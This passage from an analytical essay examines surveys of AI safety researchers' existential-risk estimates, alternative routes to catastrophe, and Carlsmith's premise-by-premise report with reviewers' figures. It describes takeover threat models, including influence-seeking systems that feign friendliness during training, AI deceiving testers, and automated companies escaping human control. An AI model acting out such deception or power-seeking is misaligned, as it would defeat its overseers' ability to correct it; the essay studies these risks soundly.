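The mean estimate was 42 percent among people who did only technical research and 32 percent among those who did only strategy or governance. But four of the technical researchers named MIRI as their employer, and without them the technical mean is 36 percent, so the difference is weak evidence that people who know the technology better are more worried by it.

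### Why the second survey gave higher numbers

The 2020 question covered every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that do not do what people want, so consistent respondents should have given it an equal or lower probability. Instead, its median answer was three times as high as the 2020 median.

Part of the explanation is that MIRI researchers made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. If we remove those five from the 2021 results, the mean falls from 40 to 35 percent, but the median stays at 30. Some of the people who did not name an employer may also have worked at MIRI. If we also remove everyone who did not name one, the remaining 22 have a mean of 28 percent, close to the 2020 mean of 23, and a median of 26 percent, still far above the 2020 median of 10. MIRI's larger share could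 therefore account for most of the difference between the means, but very little of the difference between the medians.

The form of the answers may have affected the medians more. Bensinger left a blank space for a number, while the 2020 survey offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001 percent. Fourteen of them were below 10 percent, and only two, 95 and 100 percent, were above 90. The middle option was 20 percent, whereas on an evenly spaced scale it would have been 50. Bensinger suggested that someone without a firm opinion might take such a list as a hint about which answers are normal. He also had to scroll down three screens to find 65 percent, though he doubted that putting the low numbers first had made much difference.

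The wording probably mattered too. A co-author of the 2020 survey pointed out that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases were supposed to mean nearly the same thing. Some respondents in 2020 may have thought only of extinction, despite the definition they were given.

The comments Bensinger collected show that answers could depend heavily on how respondents read the questions. One respondent gave 20 percent to both questions as a compromise, unsure whether to count a wonderful future that might have been far better. Another gave 50 percent to the second question but thought about 15 percent would be right on a narrower reading, because the question as written could include futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. A third gave 56 percent but would have said 38 percent on a literal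 reading, which would exclude cases where the people deploying an AI wanted something terrible.

The survey also did not specify how large a loss counts as drastic. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said that he would count the loss of even a tenth of the future's value, but he had not given respondents this threshold. Ord, by contrast, defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys most of humanity's potential. Bensinger agreed that it would have been better to include a number.

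The two surveys also went to different people. The 2020 survey included many small organisations, some of which did not work mainly on advanced AI, while Bensinger's included OpenAI and DeepMind. This difference doesn't obviously explain why Bensinger's results were higher, since OpenAI's respondents had the lowest mean of any group in 2021, and the gap between the surveys would have been wider without them.

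Finally, respondents knew that the survey came from Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and had just argued publicly that the risk was high. He warned that his argument might have influenced people who had followed it, or that they might have wanted to give answers he would approve of. He found little sign that MIRI staff had been especially keen to reply, since they made up about 15 percent of the people he contacted and 19 percent of the respondents who named an employer.

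We can't measure how much each difference contributed to the gap between the medians, because the surveys differed in all these ways at once. The scale and the wording seem the most likely causes, since the gap hardly shrinks when we exclude respondents from MIRI. Researchers may also have become more worried over the nine months, but neither survey asked them whether they had.

The second survey's median was 20 percentage points higher than the first's, though only nine months separated them. If surveys had instead shown a fall from 30 percent in 2017 to 10 percent in 2021, many readers would have concluded that the criticism had destroyed most of the community's confidence in the classic argument. Surveys from different years would have to use the same questions and the same kind of sample before a difference of this size could show that people had changed their minds.

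### Public and private estimates

One reason to run an anonymous survey was the suspicion that people give lower numbers in public. In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Bensinger argued that writers in the effective altruism movement had a record of publishing the low end of their estimates. His examples included a 2017 career guide in which 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe at 1 to 10 percent. He compared this to experts playing down their worries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each decision to sound moderate may be reasonable, but together these decisions mislead everyone about what the experts think.

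Aird, who had collected the public estimates, found that Bensinger's results were higher than most of them, ranking about fourth out of fifteen. We would expect this if people held back in public. But the 2020 survey was also anonymous, and its median of 10 percent matched the figure in Ord's book, although Ord counted only unaligned AI and only the next hundred years. Anonymity alone therefore doesn't produce high numbers. Public estimates may still be somewhat too low, but the two surveys' results are too far apart to show by how much.

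Aird also predicted the survey's findings in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a post that Bensinger published before the results came out. For the first question, Aird predicted a median of 6 percent and a mean of 14 percent, but the actual figures were 20 and 30 percent. He expected MIRI's researchers to give much higher answers than everyone else, and guessed means of 40 percent for MIRI and 7 percent for the rest. Among respondents who named their employers, the actual means were higher for both groups, at 70 and about 19 percent.

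Aird knew the published estimates better than almost anybody, but his guess at his colleagues' estimates was still off by a factor of two or three. Remembering other people's opinions from years earlier is harder than guessing their present ones, so this is another reason to distrust the recollections of 2017 from Garfinkel's question-and-answer session.

### The prediction from 2017

Bensinger's survey grew out of a disagreement about a prediction he had made in September 2017. After private correspondence with other researchers, he wrote that at least 80 percent of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10 percent to the future permanently losing a great deal of its value because researchers failed to solve at least one technical safety problem.

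He repeated this in April 2021 while arguing with Carlsmith, whose draft report put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. Shah offered to bet that the prediction was no longer true and, less confidently, doubted that it had been true in 2017. Carlsmith replied that, outside MIRI, the prediction did not fit well with what he had seen of researchers' opinions, and that he would like more public data.

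Bensinger originally meant to ask only the first question, and only of technical researchers at the five organisations. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who worked on strategy, and the researcher Carl Shulman suggested something like the second question.

Nineteen people said they worked at one of the five organisations and did technical or strategy research. Eleven of them, or 58 percent, answered the first question with more than 10 percent. Among the technical researchers, 10 out of 15, or 67 percent, did so. Both shares are well below the 80 percent he had predicted.

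Bensinger expected that this result at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017. He also thought it cast some doubt on the original prediction, and that he should have been more cautious about repeating it.

If the first reading is right, this is the best survey evidence that safety researchers became less worried during the years of the criticism. But there was no survey in 2017, so the later survey answers can only be compared with one person's impression of his colleagues. Any error in that impression would look like a change in the field. Shah's doubt about 2017 and Aird's wrong guesses in 2021 suggest that such errors are easy to make.

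The number of answers is also very small. If 80 percent of all the relevant researchers would have answered above 10 percent, a random sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such answers about 2 percent of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. For the 15 technical researchers, 10 or fewer would occur about 16 percent of the time, which is not unusual. But the 19 were not a random sample, because most of the people Bensinger contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more or less worried than the rest.

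The choice of threshold matters even more. Of the eight people who did not answer above 10 percent, five answered exactly 10. If Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of researchers would say "10 percent or more", he would have been right, because 16 of the 19 did. People tend to give round numbers, and 10 percent is especially common, so whether the prediction succeeded depends on whether it counts answers of exactly 10 percent.

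The result also depends on which question we use. Bensinger thought the first question was reasonably close to his 2017 claim, although it added a comparison with an enormous research effort. On the second question, 15 of the same 19 people (79 percent) gave more than 10 percent. That question doesn't perfectly match the claim either, since developers might fail to apply a technical solution that already exists.

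Answers also differed by employer. All 5 MIRI respondents answered above 10 percent on the first question, but only 6 of the other 14 did. If OpenAI and DeepMind grew faster than MIRI between 2017 and 2021, that alone could have lowered the overall share of answers above 10 percent.

The 2020 survey provides some independent evidence that Bensinger's prediction was too high. A median of 10 percent means that at least half of the respondents chose 10 percent or less, even for the total risk from AI. But many of them worked at other organisations, and the answer options may have drawn them towards low numbers. Together, the surveys make it fairly likely that fewer than 80 percent of researchers would have answered above 10 percent in 2020 or 2021. They provide hardly any evidence about what the same researchers would have said in 2017.

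Two comments in Bensinger's survey address more directly whether individuals had changed their minds. A technical researcher at OpenAI, who had worked in the field for about six years, wrote that their estimates had not moved much in the past two years and wondered whether to start looking for things that might change them. Another respondent said that their answer to the second question was anchored on things they had said a year or two earlier and perhaps needed revising. Like Shah's repeated 5 percent, these estimates had stayed the same partly because nobody had recalculated them.

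### Who answers, and how firmly they believe it

Both surveys asked people who had already decided that AI risk was worth their time. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023) objected to citing Bensinger's results without mentioning this selection effect. The effect seriously weakens the results as evidence that the risk is high, since people who found the arguments weak would mostly have chosen other careers.

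It also makes changes over time harder to see. Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk at 30 percent, and the criticism then persuades 40 of them that it is only 1 percent. If those 40 leave the field, a survey of the remaining 60 would still find a median of 30 percent. Recruitment could have a similar effect if only people who already believe the risk is high apply for jobs. Not every doubter leaves, since Garfinkel and Shah stayed in the field with low estimates, but neither survey tried to find those who had left.

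The same comment questioned whether giving a probability in a survey is good evidence of a stable belief about the outcome. Many of Bensinger's respondents had similar doubts about their own answers. One who put the risk at over 60 percent said that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could easily move the number by tens of percentage points. The person who gave a range of 10 to 90 percent preferred to call AI risk one of the most important problems in the world. They thought exact probabilities might help people choose a cause but were of little use to those already trying to solve the problem.

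If people's answers vary this much from day to day, averaging can cancel out some of the variation, and the median of 75 people's answers is more stable than any one person's answer. Averaging doesn't remove influences that push everyone in the same direction, such as a list with most of its options at the low end.

### Later surveys and interviews

Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, and no later survey seems to have put the same questions to the same organisations. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews with safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked the experts for their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe, but many had little confidence in their answers and complained that the question was unhelpful. They also understood the questions in different ways. Nobody from MIRI was available, so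 the average would be hard to compare with Bensinger's even if the sample were larger.

The interviews include one person, Gleave, whose earlier reasoning is on record. In 2019 his main complaint about the classic argument was that nobody had properly explained how a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. In his FAR.AI interview, he gave part of an explanation himself. He said that an AI only about as capable as he was could pose a serious risk if many copies of it could run cheaply, and asked the interviewer to imagine what a thousand copies of one person could do by working constantly. He noted that single humans had come close to taking over whole continents, so he did not find it far-fetched that many copies of a very smart AI could do the same, even without superintelligence. One of his original doubts had evidently weakened, for a reason that does not require a sudden jump in AI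 ability.

The largest recent set of estimates comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

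These figures are well above the 2020 median of 10 percent and mean of 23 percent, even though the 2020 question had no deadline. But the 2026 question also covered causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and it counted permanent disempowerment whether or not the result was bad. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that the future might still have value if humanity were disempowered.

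The sample was different too. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and guessed that this outlook made up only about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but did not think the reading sent out beforehand had influenced the answers as much as the critic suggested.

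Half of the respondents saw at least an even chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined in the survey as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Without an earlier survey of the same people, we can't tell whether the group as a whole had become more worried as AGI came to seem closer.

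## Whether the risk was moved to other routes

Researchers who stopped expecting a sudden jump could still expect AI to cause a catastrophe by another route. Between 2016 and 2021 they published descriptions of several such routes, each keeping a different part of the classic argument.

### Gradual loss of control

Christiano described two other routes to catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (March 2019). He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

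In the first half of the essay, developers can easily train a system to improve a number, such as the count of reported crimes, but have much more trouble training it to improve what the number stands for. A system can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. People notice the first failures and choose better measures, but eventually society becomes too complex for them to correct without automated help, which has the same fault. Investors, for example, own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers only persuade them that their money is having an effect. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while, and any country that slows down falls behind. In the end people lose the ability to influence society's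 direction, though they may still be alive.

This route does not require a sudden jump in capability. Its systems must pursue their targets competently, but none of them has to seek power. It also assumes a weaker version of the fragility premise, that a measure which roughly tracks what people want will lead to bad outcomes once systems optimise it hard enough.

The second half is closer to the classic argument. Training tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system will also score well, because good performance is how it gains influence. If developers favour systems that seem friendly, an influence-seeker's best strategy is to seem friendly. Such systems do useful work for years, with occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one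 that would alarm them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail, the shock spreads to others, and the influence-seekers no longer have any reason to cooperate.

In this route, catastrophe comes abruptly even though AI ability has grown gradually. The route depends fully on goal-directedness but hardly at all on the fragility of value, since influence is useful for many different goals. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He thought it very plausible that they would appear by default, but he also saw a reason for hope, because training modifies successful systems a little at a time and so might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending to do so.

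Christiano wrote that fast progress would make both problems worse, but that he was scared even if people had several years. In a fast enough takeoff, he expected much the same problems to occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. On his view, *a* in the earlier formula is larger than *b*, but *b* is still well above zero.

In the discussion of Adamczewski's essay, one safety researcher was not satisfied with the objection that people could correct badly aimed systems while they are still weak. The researcher thought an early fault might be obvious but still hard to fix, and that people might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" for the time being. The researcher still expected humanity to cope, but mostly out of general faith in people, and could not say how.

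### Competition between companies

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a catastrophe that no single system or company causes. In the main story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and form a "production web" that can run without outside help. They also supply people with very cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

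Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies, and the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course, so correcting one AI system or closing one company would not be enough to stop it.

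The production web does not need a jump, though Critch also gives a version that takes less than two years to pass the point of no return. One reader thought a slower takeoff would make both this kind of failure and takeover by a single AI less likely, but would help much less with the first. If so, *a* and *b* are close for this route, and doubts about the jump should barely reduce the risk from it. The route doesn't depend on small errors in values either, since maximising production is very far from what people want.

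It is less clear whether this scenario requires misaligned systems. An alignment researcher objected that if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, it would warn the board of what was coming and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might at first meet regularly to correct its automated chief executive, then abandon the meetings because they slow the company down. Each board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement. The objector thought that looking after people would cost an economy very little, even over cosmological time. Critch accepted this for the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could win the early competition. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether companies and their AI systems could strike a bargain, which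 is not the subject of any of the three criticised premises.

### War and misuse

AI could also make war more likely while doing what its owners want. A government with a military lead might attack before others catch up, or its rivals might attack first to prevent that attack. In one of Critch's examples, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise to answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Critch thinks it makes little difference whether the system retaliates automatically or people act on its report, because the danger comes from the countries using threats to deter each other.

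Misuse covers deliberate harm outside such a war. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* gives the example of AI that outperforms people at research and invents destructive weapons before the world has learned to control them. Ngo also suggests that a government could use automated surveillance and enforcement to make its rule permanent.

Neither route needs any of the three premises to be true. War is indirectly connected to the first premise. One reader of Adamczewski pointed out that countries race because they expect whoever gets there first to benefit from a sudden gain in ability. That expectation could start a war even if it were mistaken.

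Adamczewski thought the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale, so a researcher could become much more worried about war and misuse without adding much to the probability of existential catastrophe. This is roughly what happened to Garfinkel, whose concern about other routes rose less than his fear of accidents fell. Adamczewski also noted that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided on whether even the harm from gradual misalignment would count as existential.

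### How safety researchers divided the risk in 2020

In their 2020 survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The "Superintelligence" scenario was the classic one, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other four were war, misuse, and the two scenarios from Christiano's essay.

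The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other". *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* found it surprising that no named scenario stood out. Its writer had expected war and misuse to rank highest, since people could destroy themselves with AI before the stranger dangers had time to develop. Respondents were slightly more worried about scenarios close to their own work. People in policy gave higher probabilities to war and misuse, while technical people gave higher probabilities to misaligned systems, at roughly 15 percent versus 10.

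The medians were similar, but the respondents disagreed a lot. Sixty-four percent of them gave a probability of 10 percent or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. For the classic scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, so they were roughly halfway between agreement and complete polarisation. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

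The six medians add up to between 70 and 82.5 percent, although each person was dividing 100, because medians of separate answers don't have to add up to the whole. Suppose three people divide the risk among three scenarios, and each gives 80 percent to a different scenario and 10 percent to each of the others. Every scenario then has a median of 10 percent, and the medians add up to 30. Something similar happened in the survey. The classic scenario and the two from Christiano's essay had medians of 10 to 12.5 percent each, which would suggest a total of at most 37.5 percent for misaligned AI. But the median of the respondents' totals for those three scenarios was 50 percent.

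We also can't multiply the 10 percent median for the total risk by a median share of about 10 percent and conclude that a typical safety researcher put 1 percent on sudden superintelligence. An example with three invented researchers shows why.

| Researcher | Total risk from AI | Share from sudden superintelligence | Risk from sudden superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
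| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **50%** | **1.2%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 5 percent, about four times the true median and less than half the mean of 10.7 percent. To get the right answer, we would have to multiply each respondent's two numbers before taking the median. This matters especially if the most pessimistic respondents also favoured the classic scenario, as Yudkowsky's colleagues might.

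The authors warned that the scenarios might overlap. They had tried to prevent this, for example by excluding wars from misuse, but a real catastrophe could easily begin as a war and end with AI systems in control. They had also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so slightly different groups may have answered for each scenario. They thought their main findings held despite these problems but advised readers to treat the findings cautiously.

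The choice of scenarios may matter more than the overlap. The mean shares for the five named scenarios were all between 15 and 18 percent, close to the 16.7 percent that an even split among six options would give. People who are unsure how to divide a total often divide it roughly evenly, but individual answers were far from even, so this can't be the whole explanation. Two of the five named scenarios also came from a single essay by Christiano. If the survey had combined them, or had divided the classic scenario in two, the classic scenario would probably have received a different share.

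### Whether the risk had moved

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the classic scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. Each person was comparing their own views at two times, so newcomers with different views can't explain this result.

This is good evidence that respondents had lowered their estimates of the risk from one route, but reattribution also requires that they had raised their estimates for other routes by about as much. The paper does not report whether they had done so or how their estimates of the total risk had changed. It also offers an explanation unrelated to doubts about the classic premises: respondents might have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first, making a later sudden takeover less likely. The answers also rely on memory, which had misled even well-informed people about their colleagues'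 opinions.

Some critics of the jump kept a high total and attributed much of it to other routes. By the figures worked out earlier, about 29 of Shlegeris's 50 percentage points came from gradual takeoff. Christiano, who had argued against the jump in 2018, named several other routes in his 2023 breakdown. But neither gave a comparable breakdown from before the criticism, and Shlegeris may always have thought the risk was high even without a jump.

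The same problem affects the survey. Sudden superintelligence fell far short of a majority in 2020, but we don't know whether it ever had one, because nobody had asked safety researchers to divide the risk this way before 2018. One reader of Adamczewski had the impression that many people who worried about a jump had always thought it less than 50 percent likely, and perhaps very unlikely, but considered it worth preparing for. Such people would have started with a low *q* and had less risk to move to other routes.

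The boundaries of the field had also shifted. Another reader observed that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but the AI safety community did not yet count them as members. Once it did, the average share of the risk assigned to misuse would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. This could explain part of the even split in 2020, but not the 69 percent.

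The survey shows that doubts about a sudden takeover had not made safety researchers lose interest in misaligned AI. The median respondent still assigned half of the risk to the three scenarios that involve it, and two of those assume no sudden jump in AI capabilities. So if researchers did move risk between scenarios, some of it may have gone from one kind of misalignment to another.

### Divisions of the risk since 2023

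Christiano's breakdown from April 2023 can be roughly compared with the survey. AI takeover accounts for 22 of his 46 percentage points, or 48 percent, but in Grace's calculation from the same year, AI agents with bad goals account for 18 of her 19 points. Both had questioned the sudden jump for years, so giving up that premise does not lead people to divide the risk in any particular way. Neither separated sudden takeovers from gradual ones.

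The takeover stories had also changed by then. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy in which takeoff is continuous but fast, and people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of near-human ability. The forecast combines the speed of the classic argument with the gradual surrender of control in Christiano's essay. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that he could remove almost any one of the factors he was describing and some risk would remain, though each factor made the situation a little worse.

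*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides the risk into two kinds without estimating the probability of either. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic disruption, which weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The accumulative kind doesn't depend on any of the three criticised premises, or even on AI reaching human-level ability.

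Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Read strictly, this definition excludes a slow decline with no decisive moment. Someone who used it and came to see sudden takeover as less likely and slow decline as more likely would report a lower probability of catastrophe, even if they expected the future to be just as bad.

More recently, one longtermist writer has described colleagues shifting their focus from human extinction to dangers such as an extreme concentration of power. The possible reasons included more hope for alignment, the speed of AI progress, worries about American government, and social influences within the movement. None of these is a criticism of the classic premises, so a later shift in estimated risk from one route to another would not by itself show that the criticism caused it.

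### Keeping the conclusion and replacing the reasons

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo wrote that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons for them change, that is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. He found this more worrying when people consider the belief socially important. He accepted that several arguments for a claim usually make it more likely, but argued that weak arguments are easy to invent and that one strong argument is worth more than many weak ones.

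A sceptic in another discussion argued that if the old arguments had been sound, later writers would have refined them instead of producing new ones. A defender replied that describing a problem Bostrom overlooked does not show that Bostrom was wrong. The sceptic agreed that some later work was refinement, including the study of systems that learn a different goal from the one they were trained to pursue. But he found nothing in Bostrom's account like the slow decline described in the first half of Christiano's essay.

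The new arguments had also received less scrutiny than the old ones. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many of them amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year, and that he would not feel comfortable recommending millions of dollars of spending on that basis. He gave the example of an exchange about *What failure looks like*, which the economist Robin Hanson read as a version of the principal–agent problem. In this problem, a person hires someone, such as a doctor or a mechanic, whose interests differ from their own and whose work they can't fully check. Hanson objected that nothing in the economic research on this problem suggests that people are worse off with a cleverer agent. Christiano replied, but the discussion petered out, and Garfinkel thought somebody should have gone through the research properly.

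Ngo answered his own suspicion with an analogy he credited to Beth Barnes. If there had been a movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before anyone had built one, its members might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, political instability, or a chain reaction much larger than expected. They would have disagreed about the reasons, but they would have been right to worry. The analogy shows that people can have a confused mixture of arguments about a real danger, but not that such a mixture is a sign of one, because we already know nuclear weapons are dangerous and opponents of a harmless technology might have had just as many reasons.

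Another reply was that arguments change in any active field, so changes in the arguments for AI risk count against AI safety only if there were more of them than we would expect in a field studying a real problem. Ngo answered that he had discovered more changes than he had thought there were, and that this slightly lowered his opinion of the original arguments, from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

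Others denied that the reasons had been replaced. They saw the classic argument as a rough picture that early writers mistook for a complete one and later writers filled in. Garfinkel, who no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, accepted part of this. He thought the old and new arguments both held that people will be unable to stop systems that are more powerful than they are and have different goals, and that small but important differences in goals may be hard to rule out. He also thought the classic claims about goals were insufficient rather than false. But he did not say the same of the jump, because that premise would be false if growth turned out not to be sudden and concentrated in one place.

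Researchers may also have had an innocent reason to drop the jump, which is that the evidence had changed. One participant in the discussion with Ngo suggested that people had once thought an AI would need hundreds of separate abilities to take over the world, more than anyone could build directly, so they had to imagine a system that would improve itself. On this account, as AI succeeded at one task after another, fewer abilities seemed to be missing, and the extra step became unnecessary.

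The dates also count against the idea that people invented the new routes to save the conclusion. Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in his essay were new. Critch cites a 2016 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, older than *Takeoff speeds*, about an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops caring about them. However, the report on the 2020 survey says that almost all the routes except the classic one had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. People may have known about these routes for a long time but taken them seriously only when they needed them to support the conclusion.

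A person's own numbers would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than the history of the arguments. It would be suspicious if someone's estimate of the risk from gradual takeoff kept rising by just enough to cancel each fall in their estimate of the risk from a jump. Garfinkel's greater concern about other routes did not fully offset his lower estimate of the risk from accidents, so he at least did not protect his conclusion in this way. Grace came closer when she doubled one of her inputs because the result seemed too low, but she said openly that she was doing so, and a strong sense that a total is wrong can be a legitimate reason to re-examine its parts. Most of the other researchers have no earlier estimates by route, so they can't be checked for this pattern.

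## Estimates built premise by premise: Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Most people who published a probability of catastrophe gave only a total, so we can't tell how much of it depended on any one premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) split the case into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5 percent by 2070. Twelve people then published reviews, most with their own numbers for the same premises, so we can see where they disagreed.

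### The case without a jump

Carlsmith sees danger in AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware) and worries that some will seek power in ways their designers did not intend and that people will fail to stop them.

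Carlsmith does not assume that such systems appear suddenly. He notes that people use "takeoff" to mean several things, including a fast rise in ability, a break with earlier trends, a large lead for one group, and a system repeatedly improving itself. Takeoff could be fast, for example, without breaking from earlier trends or putting one group far ahead. He thinks each of these developments would matter, mostly by leaving less time to learn from failures, but his argument requires none of them.

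It does not require a single dominant AI system either. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it, and people could end up in a similar position among many competing AI systems.

The argument depends on a kind of goal-directedness that Shah's proof does not affect. Carlsmith avoids utility functions, and by his definition Shah's twitching robot is not a planner, because it doesn't use a model of the world to choose its actions. A planner's objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant. A planner could even consist of programs that do not plan individually. One program might propose business plans, another predict their effect on earnings and a third check whether they are legal. Together, they would pursue profit. Carlsmith expects people to build planners mainly because planning is useful, which Shah also believed.

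The fragility of value plays a smaller part in Carlsmith's argument. He thinks a system can be safe without sharing its designers' values. A cleaning robot can be safe without knowing its owner's politics, and a system that shuts down or asks for help in unfamiliar situations may be safe too. Many errors in a system's objectives would also do only limited harm. If the AI running an electrical grid wrongly cut off one of two towns during storms, people there would suffer, but the error would not endanger humanity unless the AI also resisted attempts to take the grid away from it.

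Carlsmith relies on the classic argument's claim that power helps with almost any goal, a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence, to link faulty objectives with seeking power. For example, in an OpenAI experiment, AI players rewarded only for hiding from or finding one another learned to seize movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

One objection is that most humans plan well without devoting their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that this is because power is usually hard to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. He still thinks this part of the argument is among the most likely to mislead, because it is easy to define planning loosely in one place and strictly in another.

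### The six steps

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The last column gives the total if that step were certain and the others stayed the same.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total if the step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
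| Alignment: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Failures: some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

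The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that skip a step, such as one in which someone builds a dangerous system purely out of scientific curiosity. He does not count catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so his total covers fewer routes to catastrophe than the 2020 survey did.

Carlsmith's 80 percent estimate for the incentives premise allows that useful work may not require planners. He thinks people have a poor record of judging which tasks require a particular human ability.

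Carlsmith kept his estimate for alignment to 40 percent partly because a system has to avoid seeking power only in the situations it actually meets, not in every possible one, and developers can restrict those situations. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults unless systems actively deceived their testers, and he was unsure how common such deception would be.

Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to warn people before any AI does a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. These warnings could still fail to help. Developers might train a system to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems may also cause fewer visible incidents simply because they are better at predicting what people will notice. Some developers may understand the danger and carry on regardless, as countries have with climate change.

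Modest changes to the probabilities of several steps can change the total a lot. If we raise each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points, the total becomes 12 percent, and if we lower each by ten points, it becomes 1.8 percent. When Carlsmith tried his own high and low values, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

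### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews, so the reviewers are not a random sample of any group. Soares (who then ran MIRI), Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Garfinkel have all worked on AI safety, governance or forecasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner later joined an alignment team at OpenAI. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad are philosophers. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

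| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
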